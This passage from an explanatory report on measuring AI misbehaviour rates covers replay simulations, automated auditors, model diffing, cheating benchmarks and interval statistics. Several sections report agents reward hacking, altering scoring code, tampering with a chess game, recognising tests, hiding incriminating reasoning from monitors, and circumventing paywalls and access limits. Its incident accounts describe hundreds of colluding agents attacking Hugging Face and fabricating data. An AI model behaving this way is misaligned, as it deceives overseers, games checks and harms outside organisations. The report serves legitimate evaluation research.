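The ratio *A* / *P* measures *environment fidelity*. *A* and *P* use the same model and conversations, so any difference between them beyond sampling noise must come from the simulated conditions, such as a tool that behaves differently. The ratio *B* / *A* measures *prefix shift*, the effect of using conversations from the old model's users instead of the new one's. The two effects can partly cancel. If *P* is 30, *A* is 10 and *B* is 20, the environment lowers the rate by a factor of three and the prefixes double it, so the forecast is too low by a factor of only 1.5.

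For GPT-5.4, poor environment fidelity caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they ran the model with different software from the public product's, a problem they have since fixed. This is encouraging because engineers can make a simulation more realistic, but they can't stop users' questions from changing from one month to the next.

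The prefixes still matter, because the failure rate for a typical category varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. Changes to the product during the same weeks may explain some of the variation, but the pattern suggests that testers should use their most recent conversations.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) changes the forecasting method by comparing a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, instead of with the old model's real rate. If the simulated environment halves the rate for both models, the comparison is still correct. This depends on the environment distorting both in the same way, which is less likely when only one of them has a habit that involves a particular tool. The replay of GPT-5.5's own conversations had a median error of a factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for misleading behaviour. However, OpenAI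 had changed the simulation so much that it could no longer fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 against the outcomes. The fifth step works only if the measuring procedure stays the same from one release to the next.

### Whether the model can recognise the test

A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass every test and then misbehave in use. *Evaluation awareness* refers to signs that a model can tell it is being tested. Tests built from real conversations should give fewer clues than invented ones, and Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2.

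A separate copy of the model read the full record of each run and judged whether it came from real use or from a test. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the runs in each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. The traditional tests included mathematics competition questions and standard programming exercises, and the copy relied largely on obvious signs such as an exam-style question or an instruction to produce a file called "solution.py". The real conversations it mistook for tests were mostly from people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

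The detector measures whether a reader can spot a test afterwards, but a model may not notice the same clues while it is answering, so the team also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning. In scenarios designed to tempt a model into deceiving or undermining its developers, GPT-5.2 wrote that it was probably in such a test 26.8% of the time, compared with 0.018% in real conversations and 0.007% in simulated ones. *Metagaming*, which means reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the answer, appeared in 62% of the same scenarios, 0.12% of real conversations and 0.076% of simulated ones.

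These results make it unlikely that GPT-5.2 behaved differently in the chat simulation because it recognised a test. They don't establish whether the same is true of later models, or of agents that use tools.

### Simulating an agent's tools

Replaying a chat requires only text, but an agent's run may include hundreds of actions that read or change files, databases and websites. Those files and websites have changed by the time of the test. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems would also be dangerous, because it might delete data that the test was meant to protect.

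Williams and colleagues dealt with this by having a second model play the part of the tools. When the agent under test issues a command, the second model writes the response that the real tool would probably have given. The team tried this on about 120,000 runs in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent. It gave the second model four aids:

- the record of the original run, so that an identical command can get an identical response
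- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the second model can actually execute commands
- a database of past commands and responses from other runs
- access to network services that allows it to read but not to change anything

A judge based on GPT-5.4 tested realism by comparing a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and choosing which was real. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the second model had no aids, and 49.5% of the time when that model had all four. A perfect imitation would score 50%, because the judge could only guess.

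A score near 50% shows only that this judge couldn't find the differences. In later tests with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, the simulated run won 42% of the time for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6% for GPT-6 Astra. Realistic text also doesn't guarantee accurate failure rates, so the team also replayed GPT-5.4's runs with GPT-5.4 itself. The misbehaviour rates were close to the real ones, just about within the margin of error.

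The simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model released in July 2026, has been partly tested against real use. It predicted that the new model would commit severity-3 misbehaviour more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI defines this level as behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. When employees began using the model, monitoring showed increases similar in size to those predicted. The highest rate on OpenAI's chart was about 0.25%, or one task in 400, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

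OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a larger comparison, in which Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each continued the same 54,218 coding tasks. The monitor rated 34 of Astra's runs (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%) at severity 3 or higher. If the two models were equally likely to behave this way, chance would produce a split this uneven less than once in a thousand tries.

One reason to doubt that Astra really misbehaves half as often is that it seemed to suspect a test more often. Its reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the simulated runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original runs. The last comparison is rough because the original runs came from a mixture of models. OpenAI also found nearly identical rates of metagaming in real and simulated runs. Excluding the tasks on which either model showed awareness made little difference, as Astra still had 57% fewer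 severe flags. But this would not exclude tasks on which a model suspected a test without writing that down.

The other reason is that the monitor finds misbehaviour by reading the model's reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to write down anything incriminating. The monitor may therefore catch a smaller share of Astra's misbehaviour. If it raised no false alarms and caught 90% of Sol's severe cases but only 60% of Astra's, the true counts would be about 81 and 57, a fall of 30% instead of 53%. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, disputes OpenAI's view that some of Astra's better behaviour is good news rather than a warning sign.

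### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers can't run these simulations on private conversations. The closest public substitute is WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Users agreed to have their conversations published without names in exchange for free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply to 100,000 WildChat conversations, and compared the failure rates with those in real use. The WildChat rates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for simulations from recent private conversations. The team also used WildChat to predict which of two models would do better in a category, and was right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

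For ordinary chat, the age of the conversations matters less than one might expect. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, a companion study with two more models, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) even found calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 using WildChat, at a rate similar to the real one. But for six categories connected with tools and long tasks, WildChat's errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations in the study contain no more than two user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting, so they offer few opportunities for an agent to go wrong.

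Outsiders also lack the models' private reasoning, which the graders used to detect behaviour such as concealed uncertainty. Sheahan and Carroll repeated the grading without it. The average error for misleading behaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

A public collection lets any researcher test models from rival companies on the same conversations, which private data doesn't. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and asked GPT-5.4 to judge whether anything in each reply was misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, a tool from Anthropic that tests models in invented high-stakes scenarios. The two methods ranked those 11 models almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.97).

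One explanation Sheahan and Carroll offer is that Petri's overall scores may depend largely on common faults, such as excessive compliance and weak handling of uncertainty. In that case, neither ranking would provide much evidence about rare, severe failures, and the results would not show that ordinary conversations can predict dangerous behaviour. An OpenAI model also judged OpenAI's own models, though replacing the judge with another OpenAI model barely changed the order.

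### Failures that replay misses

The most obvious gap in these simulations is rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect its simulations to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million (1 − 0.9999999^1,000,000). Importance sampling can measure rarer failures by sampling risky conversations more often and then correcting the estimate for the oversampling, but only if some of the old conversations can trigger the failure.

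People may also use a new model in new ways. If the new model can control a computer and the old one could not, few of the old model's users will have asked for anything that requires it. World events, school terms and new features also change the mix of requests, as the screenshots of Google's AI Overviews did. Testers can write scenarios by hand for some foreseeable new uses, but these won't show how often those uses will occur.

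Replaying one reply at a time leaves out the new model's effect on the rest of the conversation. Y wrote the earlier replies in each prefix, so X never has to continue from its own mistakes. If X flatters users a little more in each reply until they trust it too much, a simulation captures only one step of that process, following a history that Y wrote. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns. This is some evidence that the simplification does little harm for the failures they tracked, but they graded only the final reply and would have missed failures visible only across a whole conversation.

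The sample also omits some users and conversations altogether. OpenAI's chat study left out business customers, developers who use the models through their own software, conversations with attached files, and everyone who had not allowed the company to use their data to improve its models. A hospital that wants to know how often a model misreads an attached patient record cannot learn this directly from the results, even if every forecast was perfect.

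### Shadow running and staged release

Two older methods of testing software also use real traffic, and each fills some of these gaps. In *shadow running*, a company sends a copy of each live request to the new system while the old one still serves the user. Engineers record the new system's replies but don't show them to users. In a *staged release*, the company gives the new system to a small group of users first and widens access if nothing goes badly wrong.

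| Design | Requests come from | Who receives the new model's replies | Users react to the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment simulation | Past conversations | Researchers | No |
| Shadow running | Live conversations | Researchers | No |
| Staged release | Live conversations | A limited group of users | Yes |

Shadow running is close to a deployment simulation with no delay. Its prefixes are up to date, and it can run on the same servers as the public product, which should make the test environment more realistic. But users still respond to the old model's replies, so it has the same weakness on long conversations. As in a deployment simulation, the tester also needs to simulate an agent's tools. If the old agent has booked a flight, a shadow agent with real access would book it again.

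A staged release is the only one of the three that shows how people adapt to a new model and what happens over many turns. It can also reveal much rarer failures. If a company sends 1% of a billion daily uses to a new model, the model handles 10 million uses a day. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 uses will happen about 100 times on the first day, and one that occurs once in 10 million has a 63% chance of happening at least once that day.

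However, all of those failures happen to real people. The company also has to notice them, either by grading millions of replies or by relying on complaints, and some failures, such as a plausible but false answer, give the user no reason to complain.

The measured rate will also apply to later users only if the early users resemble them. Companies often choose early users for other reasons, such as trust or commercial importance. OpenAI gathered feedback on GPT-5.5 from nearly 200 early-access partners before release. It restricted Astra at first even among its own staff. It then gave the model to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT users to follow over the next few days, according to its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. Staff and selected organisations may use a model heavily and report problems well, but their requests are a poor sample of what the public will ask. To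 estimate the public rate, a company would need to choose some of its early users at random and continue early access long enough for the failures it cares about to occur.

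## Searching for unknown failures with chosen scenarios

A sample of ordinary requests contains few of the situations in which the worst failures happen. Suppose that one coding task in 100,000 leaves an agent with a full disk and another team's files in the way, and that the agent deletes the files in half of those cases. If a developer replays 54,218 tasks, as OpenAI did with Astra, the developer has a 76% chance of seeing no deletions. A tester who builds the situation and runs it 100 times should see about 50 deletions.

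Testers can find rare failures with much less effort by choosing inputs that are likely to expose a fault, but they no longer learn how often the tested situation arises. In this example, the failure rate within that situation is 50%, whereas the agent's overall rate of deletion is 1 in 200,000.

### Hand-built scenarios

A *scenario* is an invented situation with a task, an environment in which the agent can act, and a rule for grading what it does. The security company Gray Swan built one in which an agent has to free up space in a shared store of software files, an ordinary task that is quickest to finish by harming someone else. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, one agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

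Many scenarios test for *reward hacking*, in which an agent satisfies the check on a task without doing what the task was for. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants known shortcuts in existing coding tasks so that a program can detect whether the agent took one. This avoids the errors of model graders, but it catches only the planted shortcuts. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) instead has a model read the full record of each run and look for actions outside the rules. This can reveal shortcuts nobody planted, but the model misses some, so AISI treats its cheating rates as lower bounds.

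Scenarios sometimes expose faults that their designers weren't looking for. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote tasks to measure how well models develop software, and first tried them on people and agents to make cheating hard. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that models still found ways to cheat, including changing the code that calculated their scores. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, later used a model to search the logs of its own agent tests, which takes far less work than designing new tests, and found several cases of cheating.

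### Boundary and stress conditions

A *boundary condition* is a case at the limit of what a system should handle, such as an empty file or the last permitted attempt. A *stress condition* makes a task harder than usual, or impossible.

*You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment in which Palisade Research instructed models to win at chess against Stockfish, a program they cannot beat. OpenAI's o3 tampered with the game in 88% of its runs and never won fairly. The earlier o1-preview tried to tamper in 36% of 123 runs. Testing against an easier opponent might have missed this tendency, because a model that can win fairly has little reason to cheat. For the same reason, the 88% rate can't be used to estimate how often o3 would cheat at tasks it can do.

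Task length is another kind of stress. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) links tasks into chains that offer shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step, and uses longer chains as a stand-in for longer work.

Testers learn the most from these conditions when they start from a version of the scenario that the agent handles well and change one thing at a time. If an agent reports a missing file when it has twenty attempts left, but invents the file's contents when it has only one, the shortage of attempts is the likely cause.

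### Automated auditors

People write scenarios slowly and tend to write the ones they already have in mind. An *automated auditor* is a model that writes scenarios, acts them out with the model under test (the *target*) and varies them. Anthropic's Petri is one such auditor, and its scores closely matched the WildChat ranking.

1. A researcher writes a *seed instruction*, a short description of a situation to explore. In one, for example, the target might be an office assistant that comes across evidence of fraud in company email.
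2. The auditor turns the seed into a scenario. It writes the target's instructions, invents tools for it and plays the user.
3. The target replies or uses a tool, and the auditor makes up whatever the tool returns.
4. The auditor adapts its next message to what the target did. It can also go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else.
5. A third model, the judge, reads the whole record and scores it for qualities such as deception and flattery.
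6. The researcher reads the worst-scoring records, discards the judge's mistakes and writes new seeds.

When Anthropic released Petri in October 2025, it ran 111 seed instructions on 14 models. In some scenarios, the model being tested discovered apparent wrongdoing by its employer and could report it. Models sometimes tried to report even plainly harmless acts, such as putting sugar in sweets. A single scenario about a serious crime could not have shown this, because reporting the crime would have looked like sound judgement. The harmless versions suggest that the models were responding partly to the scenarios' resemblance to familiar whistleblowing stories.

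A more skilful auditor will elicit more failures from the same target. Failure rates from two audits are therefore comparable only if both used the same seeds, auditor and judge. Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk makes such comparisons easier by including the seed instructions and the prompts for the auditor and judge.

### Comparing two versions of a model

Someone still has to think of a seed for an auditor. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) points out that tests written by people cover only risks someone has already imagined. An alternative is to compare two versions of a model and look for anything that has changed, much as programmers compare two versions of a file.

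Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, published one such method in 2025 under the name *model diff amplification*. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* addresses behaviours that a model picks up in training but shows so seldom that standard tests miss them. At each step in writing a reply, a language model gives every possible next piece of text a score, and a higher score means a higher probability. The method runs the versions from before and after a round of training on the same text, and exaggerates the difference between their scores:

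amplified score = score after + α × (score after − score before)

The number α sets the strength of the exaggeration. In terms of probabilities, the formula multiplies each piece's new probability by (*p* after / *p* before)^α, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose a harmful reply depends on one word, and training raised the probability of that word from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 10,000. With α = 1, the amplified probability is about 1/10,000 × 100, or 1%. A test of 200 replies would have a 2% chance of including at least one harmful reply with the ordinary model and an 87% chance with the amplified one.

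The 1% only helps with searching, so the tester still has to check that the unamplified model can produce the reply and estimate how often it does. The method can't reveal a fault that both versions share equally, because the difference in scores is zero. It also requires the scores from both versions, which companies don't usually give to outsiders.

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* develops the same idea with two methods. One also exaggerates differences in scores. The other subtracts the old model's internal numbers from the new model's and keeps only the largest component of the change. The behaviours added by training were concentrated in that component, but the researchers had implanted them deliberately, and accidental faults may be less concentrated.

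A tester can also give both versions the same prompts and have another model describe any consistent differences in the replies. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) found that an improved form of this approach did about as well as a method that examines the models' internals, which outside testers often can't access. But comparing ordinary replies only reveals changes common enough to appear in them, and amplification is meant to find rarer ones.

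### Cheating rates in Gray Swan's scenarios

Gray Swan launched a public record of safety tests in December 2026. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 17 benchmarks, one of which measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. It has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and the company ran each variant five times. Each model's score is the average of its cheating rates in the 25 scenarios. These are some of the results, including several that Faisal reports:

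| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

None of these figures measures how often a model cheats on everyday tasks. Gray Swan chose situations that offer a way to cheat, and many real tasks offer no cheat worth taking. The average also weights every scenario equally, although some must be far more common in real work than others.

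Different weights can even reverse a ranking. Take two agents and two scenarios:

| | Full disk | Failing software test | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0% | 10% | 5% |
| Agent B | 16% | 2% | 9% |

Agent A has the better average. But if nine in ten of these situations in real use involve a failing test, A cheats in 9% of them and B in 3.4%. If only one task in 1,000 presents either situation, the rates across all tasks are 0.009% and 0.0034%.

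The choice of weights cannot change the order of two models if one cheats less than the other in every scenario. A large gap between their averages nearly guarantees that the order will hold. Astra's average of 0.8% over 25 scenarios means that it cheated in at most about 20% of its runs in any one of them (25 × 0.8%). Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 62.8%, so it must have exceeded 20% in at least 14. Astra would therefore stay ahead under most weightings. We can't conclude the same about Astra and Fable 5.2 from their averages, because Fable's 4.1% could come almost entirely from one scenario in which it always cheated. Chance also matters at such low rates. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

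Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 tied on Gray Swan's test, but not on a second set of scenarios. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports a cheating rate of about 10% for Fable 5.2 and about 30% for Opus 5.5. Both rates are much higher than Gray Swan's, as one would expect if the rates depend on the scenarios as much as on the models.

In the same post, peralice added a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's barely changed (57% to 53%). If Fable recognises some tests without such a line, its score understates how often it would cheat in the same situations in real use, and its ranking against models that don't recognise tests may not hold there. The result comes from one scenario, and peralice describes the work as tentative.

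Rankings for one kind of failure also shouldn't be applied to another without evidence. Google's newest models were among the strongest on a different Gray Swan benchmark, which tests whether text planted in a web page or document can hijack an agent. There is some reason to expect carry-over within the broad category of misconduct. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the view that such cheating is a warning about higher-stakes settings, and Faisal cites Anthropic research in which models that learned to cheat in training later misbehaved more seriously. That is a reason to investigate a model with a high cheating score, but it doesn't show how often the model would do anything worse than cheat.

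Failure rates can be much higher in chosen scenarios than in ordinary use. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's published tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports a destructive behaviour rate of 18% to 25% in coding tests that began with part of the run already written. Anthropic's monitoring found the model circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its outputs. The two figures count different behaviours in different units, so their ratio is meaningless, but a reader who saw only the first would badly overestimate how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use.

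### Working backwards from incidents

Real incidents are a good source of scenarios because the failures are known to be possible. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October 2026, most of them from May or June. Anthropic had published its own report a week earlier. For each case, a tester can ask which conditions made the failure possible and whether any existing test combined them.

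Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups its cases into four kinds. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a token or fee that restricted access to data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. In most cases Claude met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping, which can't happen in a benchmark where every necessary page is freely available. A better test would put the data behind an imitation paywall and count it as a success if the agent reports that it couldn't access the data.

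Because the agent had live access to the website, a mistake during the test sent the form to a real organisation. A safe version of the test needs a convincing copy of the website. To show how the agent handles loose instructions, it also needs to ask the agent to examine the form without saying whether to submit it.

A false assumption about internet access played a part in four earlier incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the evaluations' instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet. The models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. A program that tried to reach an outside address before each run, and halted the run if it succeeded, would have caught the error. A separate test can examine how the model behaves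 when the evidence contradicts its instructions. Anthropic edited the record of an incident to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, and had Claude Mythos 5 continue from there. The model still took offensive actions, while acknowledging a greater possibility of real harm.

UK AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 live internet access, with the usual safeguards off, and set it a challenge to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%, the model took actions beyond the intended scope that affected real people and organisations. This test contained the conditions for failure and produced a rate, but it had no imitation of the outside world in which the failure could happen harmlessly. AISI no longer enables internet access as standard in its cyber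 tests, and Anthropic has suspended live access in its internal evaluations, so their scenarios will now depend on how convincing their imitations of the outside world are.

A test of a single agent could not have reproduced what happened at OpenAI in July 2026. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages while they worked on a cybersecurity benchmark. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that they sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that 700 of the agents joined an attack on the company Hugging Face. The attack grew out of the agents' joint efforts to fool the benchmark's automated scorer. The failure involved many agents with the same goal and several days to use an unapproved channel, so a test would have to run a large group for that long in a sealed environment,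 with a channel that the agents could discover.

Some incidents suggest tests that take much less effort to run. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* describes six cases from training or evaluation that OpenAI published in September, including attempts to conceal mistakes and fabricate data. A tester can check for fabrication by withholding a file that the task requires and seeing whether the agent admits that the file is missing.

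### From one incident to a family of tests

Developers rerun a *regression test* on every new version of a system to check that an old fault hasn't returned. A single replay of an incident makes a poor regression test, because a new model may avoid that exact mistake and still make a similar one. Anthropic's researchers have called concrete cases "anchor points", and Anthropic expects developers to use them as starting points for measuring similar failures.

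Take an agent that got around a paywall while collecting prices for a report. The tester first rebuilds the situation with an imitation website, starting from the record of the run just before the agent went wrong. The grader checks the website's log for access to the restricted page. Next, the tester runs the original model. If it never repeats the failure, the copy probably lacks some condition that mattered. Once the failure reappears, the tester changes one condition at a time. The results might look like this:

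| Change to the scenario | Runs in which the agent got around the paywall |
|---|---|
| None | 12 of 20 |
| Instructions say to stop at any restriction | 2 of 20 |
| A free website has the same prices | 1 of 20 |
| The paywall appears after one minute instead of one hour | 11 of 20 |

Loose instructions and the lack of another route apparently mattered here, but the length of the run did not. The tester can then build more scenarios with these two conditions, replacing the paywall with a locked folder or a refused database query.

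The family also needs cases where going ahead is correct. For example, if the user has paid for a website and supplied a password, the agent should log in. Without such cases, an agent could pass every test by refusing to open any restricted page. Evaluators would also be wise to withhold some variants from the people who train the model, because training may otherwise remove the fault only from the scenarios they know about.

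### Why a list of incidents gives no rate

Incidents show which failures are possible, but a list of them can't give a failure rate without a measure of how much the system was used. If an agent causes 100 reported incidents in January and 150 in June, its failure rate rose by half if people used it equally in both months, but fell by half if they used it three times as much in June.

Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from public posts. A model labelled 121 of them (3.4%) as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. The 3.4% is a share of unverified reports, and people are more likely to write about a deleted database than a badly named file. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is also selective, since it omits some cheating attempts that METR found in its own evaluations.

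The number of published cases also depends on how hard a company looks for failures. In September, OpenAI introduced a new internal process for reporting safety problems (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*), so its count could rise even if its agents behaved no worse. It rated two of the four cases it added in October "critical", and it took months to discover or disclose them.

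Anthropic's search for incidents like its four cybersecurity cases provides several denominators for calculating a rate. A first scan of about 141,000 records, from cyber evaluations in which Claude might have had internet access, found three incidents, or one in 47,000. The company found the fourth in a set of records that this scan had missed. It then searched about 481 million records of many kinds. An initial filter picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe, a rate of one in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower than the first, mostly because the wider search included a vast number of runs unrelated to attacking computers.

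## How many trials are needed

Ten trials and ten million trials without a failure both give a measured failure rate of zero, but the true rate could be much higher in the first case.

### The rule of three

Suppose that each trial fails with probability *p* and that the trials are independent, so that one result gives no information about the next. The chance that *n* trials all succeed is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean test, the tester sets this chance to 5%:

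(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

By the *rule of three*, if a system has no failures in *n* trials, 3/*n* is an upper 95% bound on its failure rate. If the rate were higher than that, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials would be less than 5%.

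After 1,000 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%. At a million uses a day, that rate would mean 3,000 failures a day. To show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, a tester needs about 300,000 trials without a failure for 95% confidence, or about 460,000 for 99%.

If failures do occur, the tester needs more trials to support the same claim:

| Failures in the test | Upper 95% bound | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 100,000 |
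|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 / *n* | 300,000 |
| 1 | 4.7 / *n* | 474,000 |
| 2 | 6.3 / *n* | 630,000 |
| 5 | 10.5 / *n* | 1,050,000 |

A test that allows no failures will also reject many good systems. A system that fails once in 200,000 uses fails half as often as the target allows, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 300,000 trials without a failure. A system would have to fail less than about once in 5.8 million uses to have a 95% chance. A tester who expects the system to beat the target only modestly should plan a longer test that allows a few failures.

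### Intervals for small counts

A 95% *confidence interval* is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in 95% of repeated tests. AI developers have often published scores without one. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, urged them to borrow standard methods from other sciences, starting with the normal approximation. If *r* is the measured rate, the interval is:

*r* ± 1.96 × √(*r*(1 − *r*) / *n*)

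This works well for a benchmark of several thousand questions on which a model scores 70%. But when there are no failures, *r* is zero and the interval runs from zero to zero, as if the system were certain never to fail. A 1,000-trial test has a 37% chance of showing no failures when the true rate is 1 in 1,000 (see the earlier table), so the supposed 95% interval contains the true rate only about 63% of the time.

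Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured the problem on simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions. The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies the normal approximation for large samples. With 100 questions, 95% intervals based on the CLT captured the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The simulated models had true success rates spread evenly from 0% to 100%, so this average understates the problem for rare failures. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed results, also performed poorly. It can't help after a test with no failures because there are none to resample.

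Three other methods work better near zero:

- The *Clopper–Pearson* interval includes every true rate at which a result at least as extreme as the observed one, in the same direction, would have at least a 2.5% chance. It captures the true rate at least 95% of the time, and usually more often, so it tends to be too wide.
- The *Wilson* interval tests each possible true rate using the spread that this rate would produce, instead of the spread estimated from the observed rate.
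- The *Jeffreys* interval is Bayesian, which means that it combines the data with a starting belief. The starting belief here has the same effect as adding half a failure and half a success to the results.

For a test of 1,000 trials, the four methods give these 95% intervals:

| Failures | Normal approximation | Clopper–Pearson | Wilson | Jeffreys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 0.37% | 0% to 0.38% | 0% to 0.25% |
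| 1 | −0.10% to 0.30% | 0.003% to 0.56% | 0.02% to 0.56% | 0.01% to 0.47% |
| 5 | 0.06% to 0.94% | 0.16% to 1.16% | 0.21% to 1.17% | 0.19% to 1.09% |

After a test with no failures, the Clopper–Pearson limit is 0.37% instead of the rule of three's 0.3% because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% error at each end. The Jeffreys limit is a third lower than Clopper–Pearson's, mainly because its prior favours rates near zero. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval whose prior treats all rates as equally likely. For a safety claim, the extra width of Clopper–Pearson may be worth accepting because it is more cautious. Testers should choose the method before they see the results.

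### Related prompts

All these calculations assume independent trials, but testers often write prompts in groups, such as four questions about the same document. If a model misreads the document, it may get all four wrong.

The *intraclass correlation*, written ρ, measures how similar results are within a group. It is 0 if prompts in the same group are no more alike than any others, and 1 if they always succeed or fail together. For a group of *m* prompts, each with variance σ², the variance of the total is *m*σ² plus *m*(*m* − 1)ρσ² for the pairs that vary together. Dividing by *m*σ², the variance for independent prompts, gives the *design effect*:

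1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

With groups of four and a correlation of 0.15, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.15 = 1.45. A test of 544 prompts therefore gives about as much information as 375 independent ones (544 ÷ 1.45). If no prompt fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.8%, instead of the 0.55% it would be if all 544 were independent. In the earlier example of a booking agent that always fails for passengers born on 29 February, the correlation between repeated bookings for one passenger is 1, so booking 100 times for each of 100 passengers provides only 100 independent trials.

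The effect can be large in real benchmarks. Miller found that grouping made the standard error about three times as large on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. By the same arithmetic, those questions give only about as much information as 1,000 independent ones.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, compared the formula's predictions with the spread of real scores. One benchmark fills templates for school mathematics problems with different details, and results on problems from the same template had a correlation of about 0.74. Across repeated tests of 100 problems, the standard deviation of the score was 2.7 percentage points when every problem came from a different template and 9.2 points when all 100 came from ten templates. By the formula, the second set is equivalent to only about 13 independent problems. The formula predicted that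 the standard deviation would increase by a factor of 2.8, but it increased by a factor of 3.5. Qiu attributes the gap to the small pool of templates. A test with 100 different templates uses much of the pool, so its scores vary less from one test to the next than the formula assumes.

For software tasks from the same code repository, the correlation was only about 0.04. Even so, 40 tasks from two repositories provided about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random, because each repository contributed so many tasks.

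Testers can't reliably measure correlation in a test with very few groups, so they need earlier data. Qiu found that results from ten earlier coding systems were enough to predict the spread for a typical new one to within 3%, as long as the tasks came from at least two repositories. These correlations describe ordinary success and failure, but a rare fault that depends on one unusual document could be much more concentrated.

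### Comparing two models

A developer often wants to know whether a new model fails less often than the old one. The *power* of a test is its chance of detecting a difference that really exists. For two small failure rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of trials needed for each model is approximately:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p*₁ + *p*₂) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power. To tell a rate of 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 20,000, a tester needs roughly 470,000 trials of each model. Detecting a fall of only 10%, from 1 in 10,000 to 0.9 in 10,000, takes about 15 million trials of each.

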